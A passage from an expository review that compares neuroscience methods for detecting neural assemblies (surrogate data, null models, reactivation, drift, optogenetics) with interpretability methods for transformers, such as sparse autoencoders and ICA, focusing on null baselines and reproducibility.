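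Two unrelated signals that both change slowly can also seem significantly correlated, because standard tests treat every sample as independent (Harris, 2020, *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*). The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a satirical demonstration from 2021 in which Guido Meijer found that the activity of 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

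Common input is a third source of co-activity. Two neurons that respond to a flash of light will fire together even if they aren't connected. If the experiment repeats the flash many times, a researcher can compare one neuron's response in one trial with the other's response in a different trial. Both neurons still respond to the flash, so this shows how much correlation the flash alone produces.

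### What surrogate data keep and destroy

When no formula describes what chance would produce, neuroscientists alter the recording to remove the coordination between neurons, then rerun the analysis on the altered versions, called surrogates. Each type of surrogate keeps some properties of the spike trains and destroys others, so the choice of surrogate determines what counts as an assembly.

| Surrogate | What it keeps | What it destroys |
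|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the bins | Each neuron's distribution of counts | All timing |
| Shuffling the intervals between spikes | The lengths of the intervals | Their order, and rises and falls in firing rate |
| Circular shift | Almost all of a neuron's own pattern over time | Its alignment with other neurons, including shared responses to a stimulus |
| Jittering each spike | Slow changes in firing rate | Fine timing, including the neuron's own rhythm |
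| Shifting whole trials | The neuron's pattern within each trial | Precise alignment between neurons |

A circular shift can make unrelated neurons look significantly correlated when their firing rates drift, even though it barely changes either neuron's activity. Suppose two unrelated neurons both speed up steadily during a recording. Ignoring noise, their firing rates have a correlation of 1. Shifting one of them by a fraction *s* of the recording changes the correlation to 1 − 6*s*(1 − *s*), which can be as low as −0.5. Only 5% of random shifts give a correlation above 0.85, so the original value of 1 looks significant. This happens because the shift joins the fast end of the recording to its slow beginning, creating a sudden drop in firing rate that the real neuron never shows.

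Harris compared several methods on simulated drifting signals and got the best results from "pseudosessions". These require the experimenter to generate one of the two signals at random, such as the order of the stimuli. The experimenter can then generate many more in the same way and check whether the neuron correlates just as strongly with them. This doesn't work for two neurons, since the experimenter generates neither signal, but it does work for a transformer, because researchers know the random process that sets its initial weights and can run it again.

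Jitter has a less obvious flaw. Its simplest form, uniform dithering, moves every spike by a random amount, often up to 15 to 25 milliseconds in either direction. Stella, Bouss and colleagues (2022) found in *Comparing Surrogates to Evaluate Precisely Timed Higher-Order Spike Correlations* that this makes chance patterns look significant. Real neurons rarely fire twice within a few milliseconds, but dithering can move two of a neuron's spikes into the same bin, and methods such as frequent item set mining then count them as one.

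Dithering can greatly reduce the number of chance coincidences. Suppose a neuron fires 60 spikes per second and never fires twice in the same 5-millisecond bin, so 30% of its bins contain a spike. If dithering makes the spike times completely random, some spikes share a bin, and only 26% of bins contain one. Four such neurons would then coincide by chance about 44% less often in the surrogates than in a real recording of independent neurons, so ordinary coincidences in the recording would look like evidence of an assembly. *Inferring information flow in spike-train data sets using a trial-shuffle method* uses a version of jitter that avoids this loss by choosing another bin whenever the new one already contains a spike.

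Stella and colleagues compared six surrogate methods on simulated spike trains. The simulations matched the firing rates in recordings from the motor cortex of two macaques, but had no precise coordination between neurons. Uniform dithering produced many false patterns, and the other five methods did better. The most robust was trial shifting, which moves all of a neuron's spikes in a trial by the same amount and chooses a new amount for each neuron and trial. With this stricter test, the real recordings still contained several highly significant patterns. However, all six methods blurred a jump in firing rate from 10 to 80 spikes per second, which could itself produce false patterns.

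Picado-Muiño and colleagues also use surrogates to decide which frequent sets of neurons to keep. With millions of possible sets, some will fire together several times by chance, so their method discards a set if any set of the same size fires together equally often in the surrogates.

One test used data with a planted assembly of seven neurons that fired together seven times. The method returned 11 sets, which were the assembly itself and ten sets that overlapped with it. The older Accretion method returned 66 sets, of which only seven were related to the assembly and none matched it exactly. This approach requires many surrogates. Testing 30 combinations of size and frequency at an overall significance level of 1% takes 3,000.

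### Population structure as a by-product

Elsayed and Cunningham asked in 2017 whether patterns in the activity of whole populations of neurons might be by-products of simpler properties. They generated random data that had the same correlations across time, neurons and experimental conditions as a recording (described in Li, 2018, *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*). A pattern counts as more than a by-product only if it is stronger in the recording than in the random data.

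The main example was the motor cortex, where activity during a reach rotates when plotted along its principal components. The matched random data also showed some rotation, but the recorded rotation was significantly stronger.

Li objects that this null model may include part of the structure that researchers want to find. A circuit in which one group of neurons excites another while suppressing itself can produce rotation, and it also makes the neurons correlated. Random data with the same correlations therefore reproduce some of the circuit's behaviour.

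When PCA is used to find assemblies, it uses only the correlation matrix, so it would find exactly the same components in random data with the same matrix. Such data therefore can't serve as a null model for PCA, but they can for ICA, which should find no stable directions in them if they are Gaussian.

### Why independence is the wrong null for a transformer

The Marčenko-Pastur bound applies to independent neurons. MLP neurons cannot be independent, even before training, because each layer has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions.

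In Llama-3.1-8B, the inputs to the 14,336 neurons of an MLP layer are all weighted sums of the same 4,096 numbers. Their correlation matrix has 14,336 eigenvalues, which add up to 14,336. But 4,096 numbers can vary in at most 4,096 independent directions, so at least 10,240 of the eigenvalues are zero. The rest must average at least

14,336 / 4,096 = 3.5

For a million independent tokens, the bound is about 1.25, so the typical nonzero eigenvalue is almost three times the bound, whatever the network has learned. If the weights are random and the 4,096 coordinates are independent and vary equally, the nonzero eigenvalues range from about 0.76 to 8.2. Roughly 3,700 of them exceed the bound, so the standard procedure would report that many assemblies in a layer that has learned nothing.

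These figures are for the neurons' inputs, and the nonlinearity weakens the correlations. With an ordinary ReLU and Gaussian inputs, small correlations shrink to about 73% of their size, and the 4,096 large eigenvalues average about 2.8. Each of Llama's neurons instead passes one weighted sum through a smooth nonlinearity and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. For random weights and inputs with a standard deviation of 1, a rough calculation gives an average of about 1.3 for these eigenvalues. Around half of the 4,096 would still exceed the bound.

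Shuffling each neuron's activations separately would not reveal the problem, because it would bring all the eigenvalues back within the bounds and so seem to confirm that the assemblies were real. A neuroscientist would recognize the problem as common input, since every neuron in the layer receives input from the same residual stream. In a transformer, unlike in a brain, researchers know the wiring exactly, so they can build the common input into the null model instead of guessing at it.

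### SAEs on untrained transformers

The most direct way to do this is to run the same analysis on a transformer with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

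- the ordinary trained model
- a model whose weights are all random, with the same mean and variance as in each of the trained weight matrices
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the start and end of the network
- the model at initialization, before any training
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector every time a token occurs, so the input contains no information about the text

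The SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 active on each token. For each SAE, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents and had Llama 3.1 70B describe the text that activated each one. They then gave Llama new examples with some tokens marked and had it use the description to judge whether the latent had activated on those tokens.

These scores were near chance for the control but often similar for the trained and random models. Explained variance and the similarity between the original and reconstructed activations also did not clearly distinguish the trained model from the random ones. For two models, the researchers also trained the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million and got much the same results.

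The trained and random models did differ when Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread across different tokens. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the random models it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. One latent in a random version of Pythia-6.9B responded to "small" and another to "tasks", while a latent in the trained model responded to phrases about economic development. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

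SAEs trained on a random network can learn single-token latents because the network still gives every occurrence of a token, such as "tasks", the same starting vector, and later layers only partly scramble it. The SAEs for Pythia-6.9B also have about 262,000 latents, roughly five times the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, which is enough for every token to have its own.

The SAEs for Pythia-70M have only about 33,000 latents, fewer than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. This may partly explain why the gap between trained and random models was clearer in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues note that earlier work also found a clear gap in one-layer transformers and in transformers trained on chess games.

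Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations for their results. Text may already consist of sparse features in superposition, which random layers preserve. If an activation is a sum of feature directions, multiplying it by any matrix gives a sum of new directions with the same strengths. Random layers may also create apparent sparsity, since in toy experiments even Gaussian inputs became easier for an SAE to represent after passing through a random MLP. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores are not evidence that SAEs find learned features in trained models, but they do not conclude that SAEs fail to find them.

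The same caution applies to ICA. Just over a third of the components that Liu and Han's experts labelled responded mainly to particular words, and a random network might well produce many such components. Components that respond to topics or sentence structure are probably better evidence of learning.

### Random directions on real activations

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained language model and randomizes parts of the SAE instead. It starts with synthetic data with known features, made from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present at a time. The SAEs' number of latents and target number of active latents matched the data.

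When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. A BatchTopK SAE, for example, had latents with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to find the features, and the other SAEs' training failed to use it.

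In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. This makes the result better than it sounds, because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%, but a researcher looking for a rare feature would still probably miss it.

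These data are also unusually crowded. With 20 features of strength 1 in 100 dimensions, the typical interference is √(20/100), or 0.45, compared with about 0.21 for SynthSAEBench's 34 features in 768 dimensions. On that benchmark, the same four types again had high explained variance and, apart from TopK, poor recovery. Matryoshka SAEs came last, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found them best at recovery, so training details evidently matter a great deal.

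For real activations, the researchers used three baselines. The first fixes the latents' directions at random values and trains only the encoder. The second lets each direction change but keeps its cosine similarity with its random initial direction at 0.8 or more. The third fixes the encoder's directions at random values and trains the decoder and the activation thresholds. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

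| Test | Fully trained | Directions nearly fixed | Directions fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

On a test of how well a language model could describe the latents, the SAE with nearly fixed directions scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. The paper concludes that the baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every test. The baseline with fixed directions comes closest in probing, and the one with nearly fixed directions comes closest in causal editing.

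The nearly fixed directions are also less random than they sound, because training can still move them substantially toward a feature. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point. With 73,728 starting points, some latent could reach a similarity of about 0.67 to a given feature. That is higher than the average of 0.465 that an ordinary SAE achieved in Korznikov and colleagues' sparse language model.

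Fixing the directions is a stricter test of whether they matter, but the encoder can still learn which tokens should activate each latent. Sparse probing uses only the activations, so latents can score well even if their directions are meaningless. When the encoder is fixed, good scores can still come from selecting the best-matching latents, because a few of tens of thousands of random activation patterns will match almost any concept fairly well.

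The trained SAEs have an advantage over the baselines. Across three layers of two models, they explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the methods are equally good. With five latents, the trained SAE beat the best baseline in the table by 0.05, well above the 0.012 that Chanin found could easily be noise.

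The causal editing test measures whether an edit can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. The score averages success at changing the first and preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. In the other two layers, trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52, so these results provide little evidence about either. One baseline that explained none of the variance still scored 0.485.

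The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE train all three baselines alongside it and compare them on each test separately.

### What a suitable null would preserve

A null model for transformer features should keep everything that produces structure without learning. This includes the text itself (with its common and rare tokens and long runs on one topic), the number of neurons and dimensions, the sizes of the weights, and the massive activations that can dominate PCA. The null model should remove different things depending on the claim being tested.

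| Claim | Possible null | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The network learned these features | A network with random weights, given the same text | Everything learned in training |
| This MLP layer groups its neurons in a meaningful way | The trained network with random input weights in that layer | What the layer itself learned |
| The directions reflect more than correlations | Gaussian data with the same covariance | Sparsity and other non-Gaussian structure |
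| These particular neurons belong together | Groups of the same size with their members shuffled | The choice of members |

No single null model is enough. Gaussian data are too easy to beat, because single-token features are strongly non-Gaussian even in a random network. A random network may also be too easy to beat, since it usually lacks the massive activations and strong correlations of a trained one. Randomizing only one layer avoids this problem, but that layer still receives features learned by earlier layers, so a method could attribute those features to the wrong layer. Li's objection also applies, because a null model that preserves more of the trained network may hide more real structure.

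Computing time is another constraint. Each SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so training one for each of the 3,000 surrogates in Picado-Muiño and colleagues' example would take about four years of processor time. Picado-Muiño and colleagues could analyse 10,000 surrogate spike trains in about two minutes. Computing the eigenvalues of an MLP layer probably takes minutes, so comparing a trained layer with hundreds of random ones is much more practical for PCA than for SAEs.

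## Whether the same units are found again

A real assembly or feature should turn up again when researchers repeat the search from a different random start, with new data or in another recording session. Changing only the random start tests whether the algorithm gives the same result each time, and using new data tests whether the result depends on the sample. In another session with the same animal, the result may also differ because the neurons have changed. A trained transformer's weights stay fixed, so if a second search gives a different result, the cause must be the method or the data.

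### Waking assemblies in sleep

Neuroscientists often find assemblies while an animal is awake, then keep the weights fixed and check whether the same patterns return in sleep, instead of searching for assemblies again. Peyrache and colleagues did this with principal components. Shin, Satchell and colleagues (2026) did it with the full PCA and ICA procedure in *REM sleep prefrontal high-frequency oscillation chains mediate distinct cortical–hippocampal reactivation patterns*. They recorded from ten rats that learned a maze over eight sessions in one day, with a rest before and after each session.

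The researchers compared how strongly each assembly in the prefrontal cortex was activated during sleep before and after a maze session, using the same neurons and weights. The assemblies were stronger afterwards. This comparison is a good control because both sleeps are close in time to the maze session. An artefact, such as one neuron mistakenly counted as two, should be about equally strong in both.

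Reactivation was also stronger during ripples, the short bursts of fast oscillation in non-rapid eye movement (non-REM) sleep, than during similar bursts in REM sleep (2.01 against 1.56). The assemblies mostly peaked together around non-REM ripples, but peaked one after another around chains of REM bursts. To test whether this order was consistent, Shin and colleagues split the REM events randomly into halves and compared the assemblies' peak times. The correlation between halves averaged 0.23, against −0.02 in shuffled data. The order is therefore probably real but only weakly consistent, since peak times in one half predict only about 5% of the variance in the other.

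Abbaspoor, Aljishi and Hoffman (2026), in *Experience reorganizes content-specific memory traces in macaques*, found similar reactivation in two monkeys that had learned sequences of pictures. Assemblies linked to a sequence were reactivated more strongly when that sequence was the last one the monkeys performed before sleeping. But some assemblies gradually grew stronger or weaker during the task and sleep. The researchers point out that PCA and ICA assume an assembly stays the same throughout the session used to find it. A fixed set of weights can therefore miss an assembly that has changed.

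An incorrect set of fixed weights can also pass the sleep test. In the earlier example, two five-neuron assemblies share two neurons. If PCA merged them into one component and only the first assembly were active in sleep, that component would still respond about two-thirds as strongly as the correct weights would. Reactivation is good evidence that some of these neurons work together, but weaker evidence that the method has divided them correctly.

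Searching again from scratch is a stricter test. *An investigation of Hebbian phase sequences as assembly graphs* extracted assemblies separately from recordings made before, during and after rats explored new objects. The number of assemblies changed little, and in the rat with the most assemblies, they were substantially similar across periods. *Time cell sequences during delay intervals are not dependent on brain state* ran ICA separately on recordings with a treadmill on and off, and found 67 assemblies with it on and 106 with it off. Many of the 67 matched one of the 106, with a correlation between weights of at least 0.5, but many of the 106 had no match. It's hard to tell how much of this difference comes from ICA and how much from the animals' behaviour.

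### When the neurons change

Over longer periods, the neurons that carry a function can change even when the animal's behaviour does not. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes an influential study by Driscoll and colleagues. In mice that had already mastered a maze, neurons in the parietal cortex gradually changed the locations at which they were most active. A decoder trained on one day's activity therefore became less and less accurate on later days.

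Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, measured drift in more than 110,000 neurons from six mice over 47 days. The population's activity at the same place in a maze had a correlation of 0.47 between neighbouring sessions and 0.12 between the most distant ones. Changes in the mice's movements did not explain most of this decline.

Peters and colleagues found that drift resembled a rotation of the whole population's activity, so it preserved the distances between the activity patterns for different places. Assembly weights from the first day could therefore fail on the last day even though the brain still represented the maze the same way.

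Pérez-Ortega, Alejandre-García and Yuste (2021) found in *Long-term stability of cortical ensembles* that some groups of neurons last for weeks. They imaged the visual cortex of mice in five-minute sessions up to 46 days apart, and counted a group as stable if it kept at least half of its neurons. About half of the groups were stable over the longest interval, and stable groups kept about 68% of their neurons.

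These figures are weaker evidence of stability than they seem. Fewer than half of the neurons were active in both of two sessions only five minutes apart, and the researchers analysed only those neurons, so group members that fell silent didn't count as losses. Shuffled data also gave an average of 0.8 stable groups, compared with 2.8 in the real recordings, so chance could account for more than a quarter of the stable groups found.

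Researchers sometimes lose track of the neurons. *Stars2Cells* compared two methods of recognizing the same neurons across imaging sessions, the first of which recovered 13.0% of the neurons from the first session and the second 41.6%. With the first method, most members of a perfectly stable assembly would seem to have disappeared. *Simultaneous two-color imaging with a dual-channel miniscope in freely behaving mice* also warns that small shifts in the microscope's view can make drift look faster than it is.

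A failed replication in a brain can therefore mean that the assembly was never real, that its members changed or that the researchers lost some of them. Drift is a convenient excuse because it can explain almost any failure. Comparing sessions that are close together helps, because if an assembly replaces 10% of its members between sessions, neighbouring sessions share 90% of them, but the first and fourteenth share only about 25%. *Purely STDP-based assembly dynamics* describes a computer model in which assemblies eventually replaced all their neurons but could still be followed in small steps.

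Assembly membership can change even over short intervals. *Flexibility of functional neuronal assemblies supports human memory* reports a drift fraction of 21% in patient recordings that lasted about half an hour. The drift fraction measures how much neurons join or leave assemblies during the session.

### SAEs from different random starts

Researchers can train two SAEs on the same activations from a transformer, so drift and lost neurons cannot explain differences between their features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports this experiment for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Each SAE had about 33,000 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, with only the random starting weights changed.

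They paired each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Two runs on a layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per SAE, shared only 30% of their latents.

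The latents without a partner had lower description scores on average, but at least one was meaningful. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its paired latent in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, so that SAE had apparently missed an interpretable feature.

The 0.7 threshold is fairly strict. If two latents each have a cosine similarity of *c* with the true feature and their errors are unrelated, their similarity to each other is about *c*². To reach 0.7, each needs a similarity of about 0.84 with the true feature. Two latents that each had a similarity of 0.8 with it would be decent approximations of the same feature but would count as different.

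Paulo and Belrose also point out that SAEs can agree because they started from the same weights. Google DeepMind trained every SAE in Gemma Scope from the same random seed, which may explain some of the similarity between SAEs for neighbouring layers.

### Unstable latents in a shared space

With enough runs, one can estimate how reliably each latent returns. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2's layer 7, each with 16,384 latents. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had one with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% were stable, 10% were unstable and the remaining 38% were in between. They then compared different types of SAE:

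| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |

The older ReLU SAEs were by far the most stable but had the worst reconstruction. As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of the TopK SAEs' latents fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

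Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned parts of words. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for this difference in frequency, still did less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same part of activation space. They tested this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features could point in any direction and 20 more lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the plane, but the directions of their latents within it differed from seed to seed.

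For GPT-2, the evidence is weaker. The unstable latents' directions occupied an effective 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size would overlap a lot by chance. A classifier trained to recognize unstable latents by their directions in one SAE did about as well on other SAEs, which is better evidence. The unstable latents therefore seem to come from a consistent but large region.

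Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite this result to argue that the stable level of description may lie above individual features. Representational drift in the brain similarly changes individual neurons' roles while preserving the geometry of the population. But drift is a change in the neurons' activity, whereas two SAEs can give different descriptions of the same unchanged transformer.

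Stability across seeds also distinguished a trained network from a random one, which description scores had failed to do in Heap and colleagues' experiments. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most latents no longer reappeared across seeds, although many still had good descriptions. Repeated runs are therefore a useful check on whether an SAE has found something the network learned. They can also improve the SAE. A new SAE built from the latents that reappeared most often, then trained briefly, explained almost the same amount of variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents.

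### More data and the same features

An SAE can perform well long before its individual latents become reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. The results for Gemma 2 2B were:

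| Training tokens | ReLU latents shared with the reference | BatchTopK latents shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

With 25 or 50 million tokens, reconstruction was usually very close to the reference. Sparse probing scores were broadly similar at every size, and several other scores fluctuated without improving consistently.

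Ghosh and colleagues explain the gap with a theorem about when two SAEs should end up with the same features. The SAEs need the same training objective, enough representative data and successful training, so that both approach the lowest possible loss. There must also be only one best set of features, apart from the order of the latents. If several sets are equally good, more data won't determine which one an SAE learns. The earlier four-latent SAE is a simple example of this, since rotating all its directions together leaves the reconstruction perfect.

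Incomplete learning probably explains part of the gap too, because the shared fraction was still rising at 50 million tokens. The main comparison doesn't include a second SAE trained on 500 million tokens, so the highest score to expect is unclear. It may be well below 100%, given Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which came from another model but with 8 billion tokens.

The scores may also be too high. Two of the paper's three example pairs of matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries (numbers 2782 and 1507). That would be extremely unlikely by chance among thousands of latents, so the SAEs probably started from the same random weights. If they did, varying the seed as well as the amount of training data would probably lower the scores.

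### No single correct dictionary

Changing the size of an SAE also changes what its latents represent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small.

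One test of completeness added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Adding a latent usually improved the reconstruction if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3.

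They then trained a "meta-SAE" on the directions of 49,152 latents to see whether the latents could be broken down. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four for each original latent. The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. Given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

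The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. A rough calculation suggests that the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5%, so the latents share components. But the other 45% is unexplained, and a latent that can be broken down could still be a useful unit. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Is ICA more stable?

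Unlike PCA, ICA starts from random values, but there are reasons to expect it to be more stable than an SAE. Whitening fixes the space ICA works in, so only a rotation is left to find, and the size of the dictionary changes only if the researcher changes the number of components.

Two components with nearly Gaussian activity are the likely exception. ICA can't separate them, so runs from different starting points can return different directions in the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data show the same ambiguity.

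A literature search found no study that repeats ICA on a language model and measures how many of the same components reappear. Liu and Han mark components that had not converged when ICA stopped, but a component can converge in one run and still differ in the next. Testing this would take little compute compared with training 96 SAEs. One could run ICA from several random starts and on separate samples of text, then match the components by cosine similarity. Comparing the spaces the components span would not help, because a full set of 768 components in GPT-2 always spans all 768 dimensions.

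### Repeating the same mistake

Repeated runs reveal only the errors that differ between them. Suppose that each run's direction combines the true feature, a mistake common to all runs and random error, at right angles to one another and with weights *c*, *b* and *e*. If the direction has length 1, then *c*² + *b*² + *e*² = 1. The cosine similarity between two runs is

*c*² + *b*² = 1 − *e*²

High agreement between runs shows only that the random error is small. A similarity of 0.9 could mean that *c* is 0.95 and the runs share no mistake, or that *c* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.81, in which case every run is badly wrong in the same way.

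PCA is the clearest example. Repeating it on the same recording mixes overlapping assemblies in exactly the same way. More data makes its estimates more precise, but they still mix the assemblies.

SAEs have similar biases. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution, so every large SAE might learn a "blue square" latent even if the network represents colour and shape separately. Feature absorption and merging features that always occur together are similar errors, because both lower the loss regardless of the starting weights.

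Equally stable methods can differ in accuracy, so stability is a poor guide for choosing between them. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were equally stable on GPT-2, but TopK recovered far more of the true features in the realistic artificial data of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The two results come from different data and settings, so they aren't directly comparable.

Agreement between methods with different biases is more convincing than agreement between runs of the same method. ICA and SAEs are suited to this comparison because ICA finds no more components than the activation space has dimensions and requires them to be uncorrelated, while SAEs have neither restriction. In GPT-2, however, ICA components were usually only moderately similar to their closest SAE latents. Even close agreement wouldn't test the assumption that activations are sums of fixed directions, because both methods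 make it and would return directions even if the network represented some features in another way.

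## What happens when the units are changed

A network may not use a group of units even if the group is reproducible and clearly not due to chance. The compiled transformer described earlier kept track of several letters that its program didn't need. These variables would be easy to find by analysing its activity, but changing them wouldn't change the answer. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change its units and see what else changes.

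### Information, effect and role

A researcher who finds an assembly or a feature might claim that its units carry information about something, affect behaviour, or have a particular role, such as recognizing a picture. Recordings alone can support only the claim about information.

Suppose neurons A and B are both active on French text, but only A influences the next word. B's activity predicts the output just as well as A's, because the text activates both. Setting each neuron to zero in turn reveals the difference, since only the change to A alters the output. This works because the researcher, rather than the text, now determines the neuron's value.

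Hu and colleagues give examples from both fields. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. Language models similarly encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require.

Knowing that a unit affects behaviour isn't enough to identify its role. In the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied, many single transistors were essential to all three games, but that reveals very little about what each one does.

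### Neurons that respond to an assembly

Pompili and colleagues, who identified the "reader" neurons mentioned at the start, tried to get closer to showing that the brain uses assemblies, but without stimulating or silencing any neurons. They found candidate assemblies in four sleeping rats with the standard PCA and ICA procedure and 15-millisecond bins. A neuron in the other brain area counted as a reader if it fired more than expected from shuffled data 10 to 30 milliseconds after an assembly was active, which is how long signals take to travel between the two areas. Besides the 347 pairs already described, they found 502 in the opposite direction, with an amygdala assembly and a prefrontal reader.

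A reader might simply respond to one influential member, or to the total number of spikes it receives. Pompili and colleagues checked this in several ways:

- They looked only at activations in which the one or two most influential members were silent. The readers still fired well above their baseline.
- They fitted a linear model to the readers' responses to members' spikes outside assembly activations, then used it to predict the responses during activations. The real responses were larger, especially after about 20 milliseconds.
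- They compared two spikes from different members with two spikes from the same member. The different members had a greater effect, but only when the spikes were less than about 25 milliseconds apart.

Here the timescale comes from how other neurons respond, which is information that co-activity can't provide. When researchers define an assembly by co-activity, they choose the timescale themselves or estimate it from the members' own firing. Reader neurons also responded more to their own assembly than to another that shared at least a quarter of its members, so the exact membership seems to matter.

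The pairings also changed with learning. More prefrontal readers changed their responses to amygdala assemblies after the rats learned to fear a sound than after control sessions. After the rats unlearned the fear, the change was in amygdala readers' responses to prefrontal assemblies, although the evidence was weaker (*p* = 0.035). Both directions match predictions from earlier work on fear.

These results are still correlations between neurons, since nobody switched an assembly on or off. A third brain area could drive both the assembly and its reader with a short delay. The comparison of spike pairs also has another possible explanation, because when two different members fire together, the rest of the assembly is probably active too, and the reader may be responding to those other neurons, including ones the electrodes missed.

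In a transformer, a researcher could run the same test by intervention. Let *E* be the change in a later neuron's activation when some earlier neurons are removed. The joint effect of neurons A and B is then

*E*(A and B) − *E*(A) − *E*(B)

If removing either of two neurons alone lowers a later neuron's activation by 1, and removing both lowers it by 5, then the two separate effects account for 2 of the 5 and the other 3 depend on the combination. Every neuron in the transformer is recorded, so an unrecorded neuron can't be responsible.

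### Switching assemblies on with light

Neuroscientists can now activate chosen neurons in a living animal. In *Imprinting and recalling cortical ensembles*, Carrillo-Reid, Yang and colleagues (2016) used one laser to image neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice and another to activate neurons genetically modified to respond to light. Stimulating a single neuron initially had little effect on the rest of the network. The researchers then repeatedly stimulated a group of neurons together. Afterwards, about 8% of the neurons in that group could each activate an associated group when stimulated alone, about 65% of the time. The stimulated group was still active together the next day.

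This is close to Hebb's original proposal. But because the experimenters chose the neurons, the result shows only that such groups can form, not that the groups in an ordinary recording formed this way.

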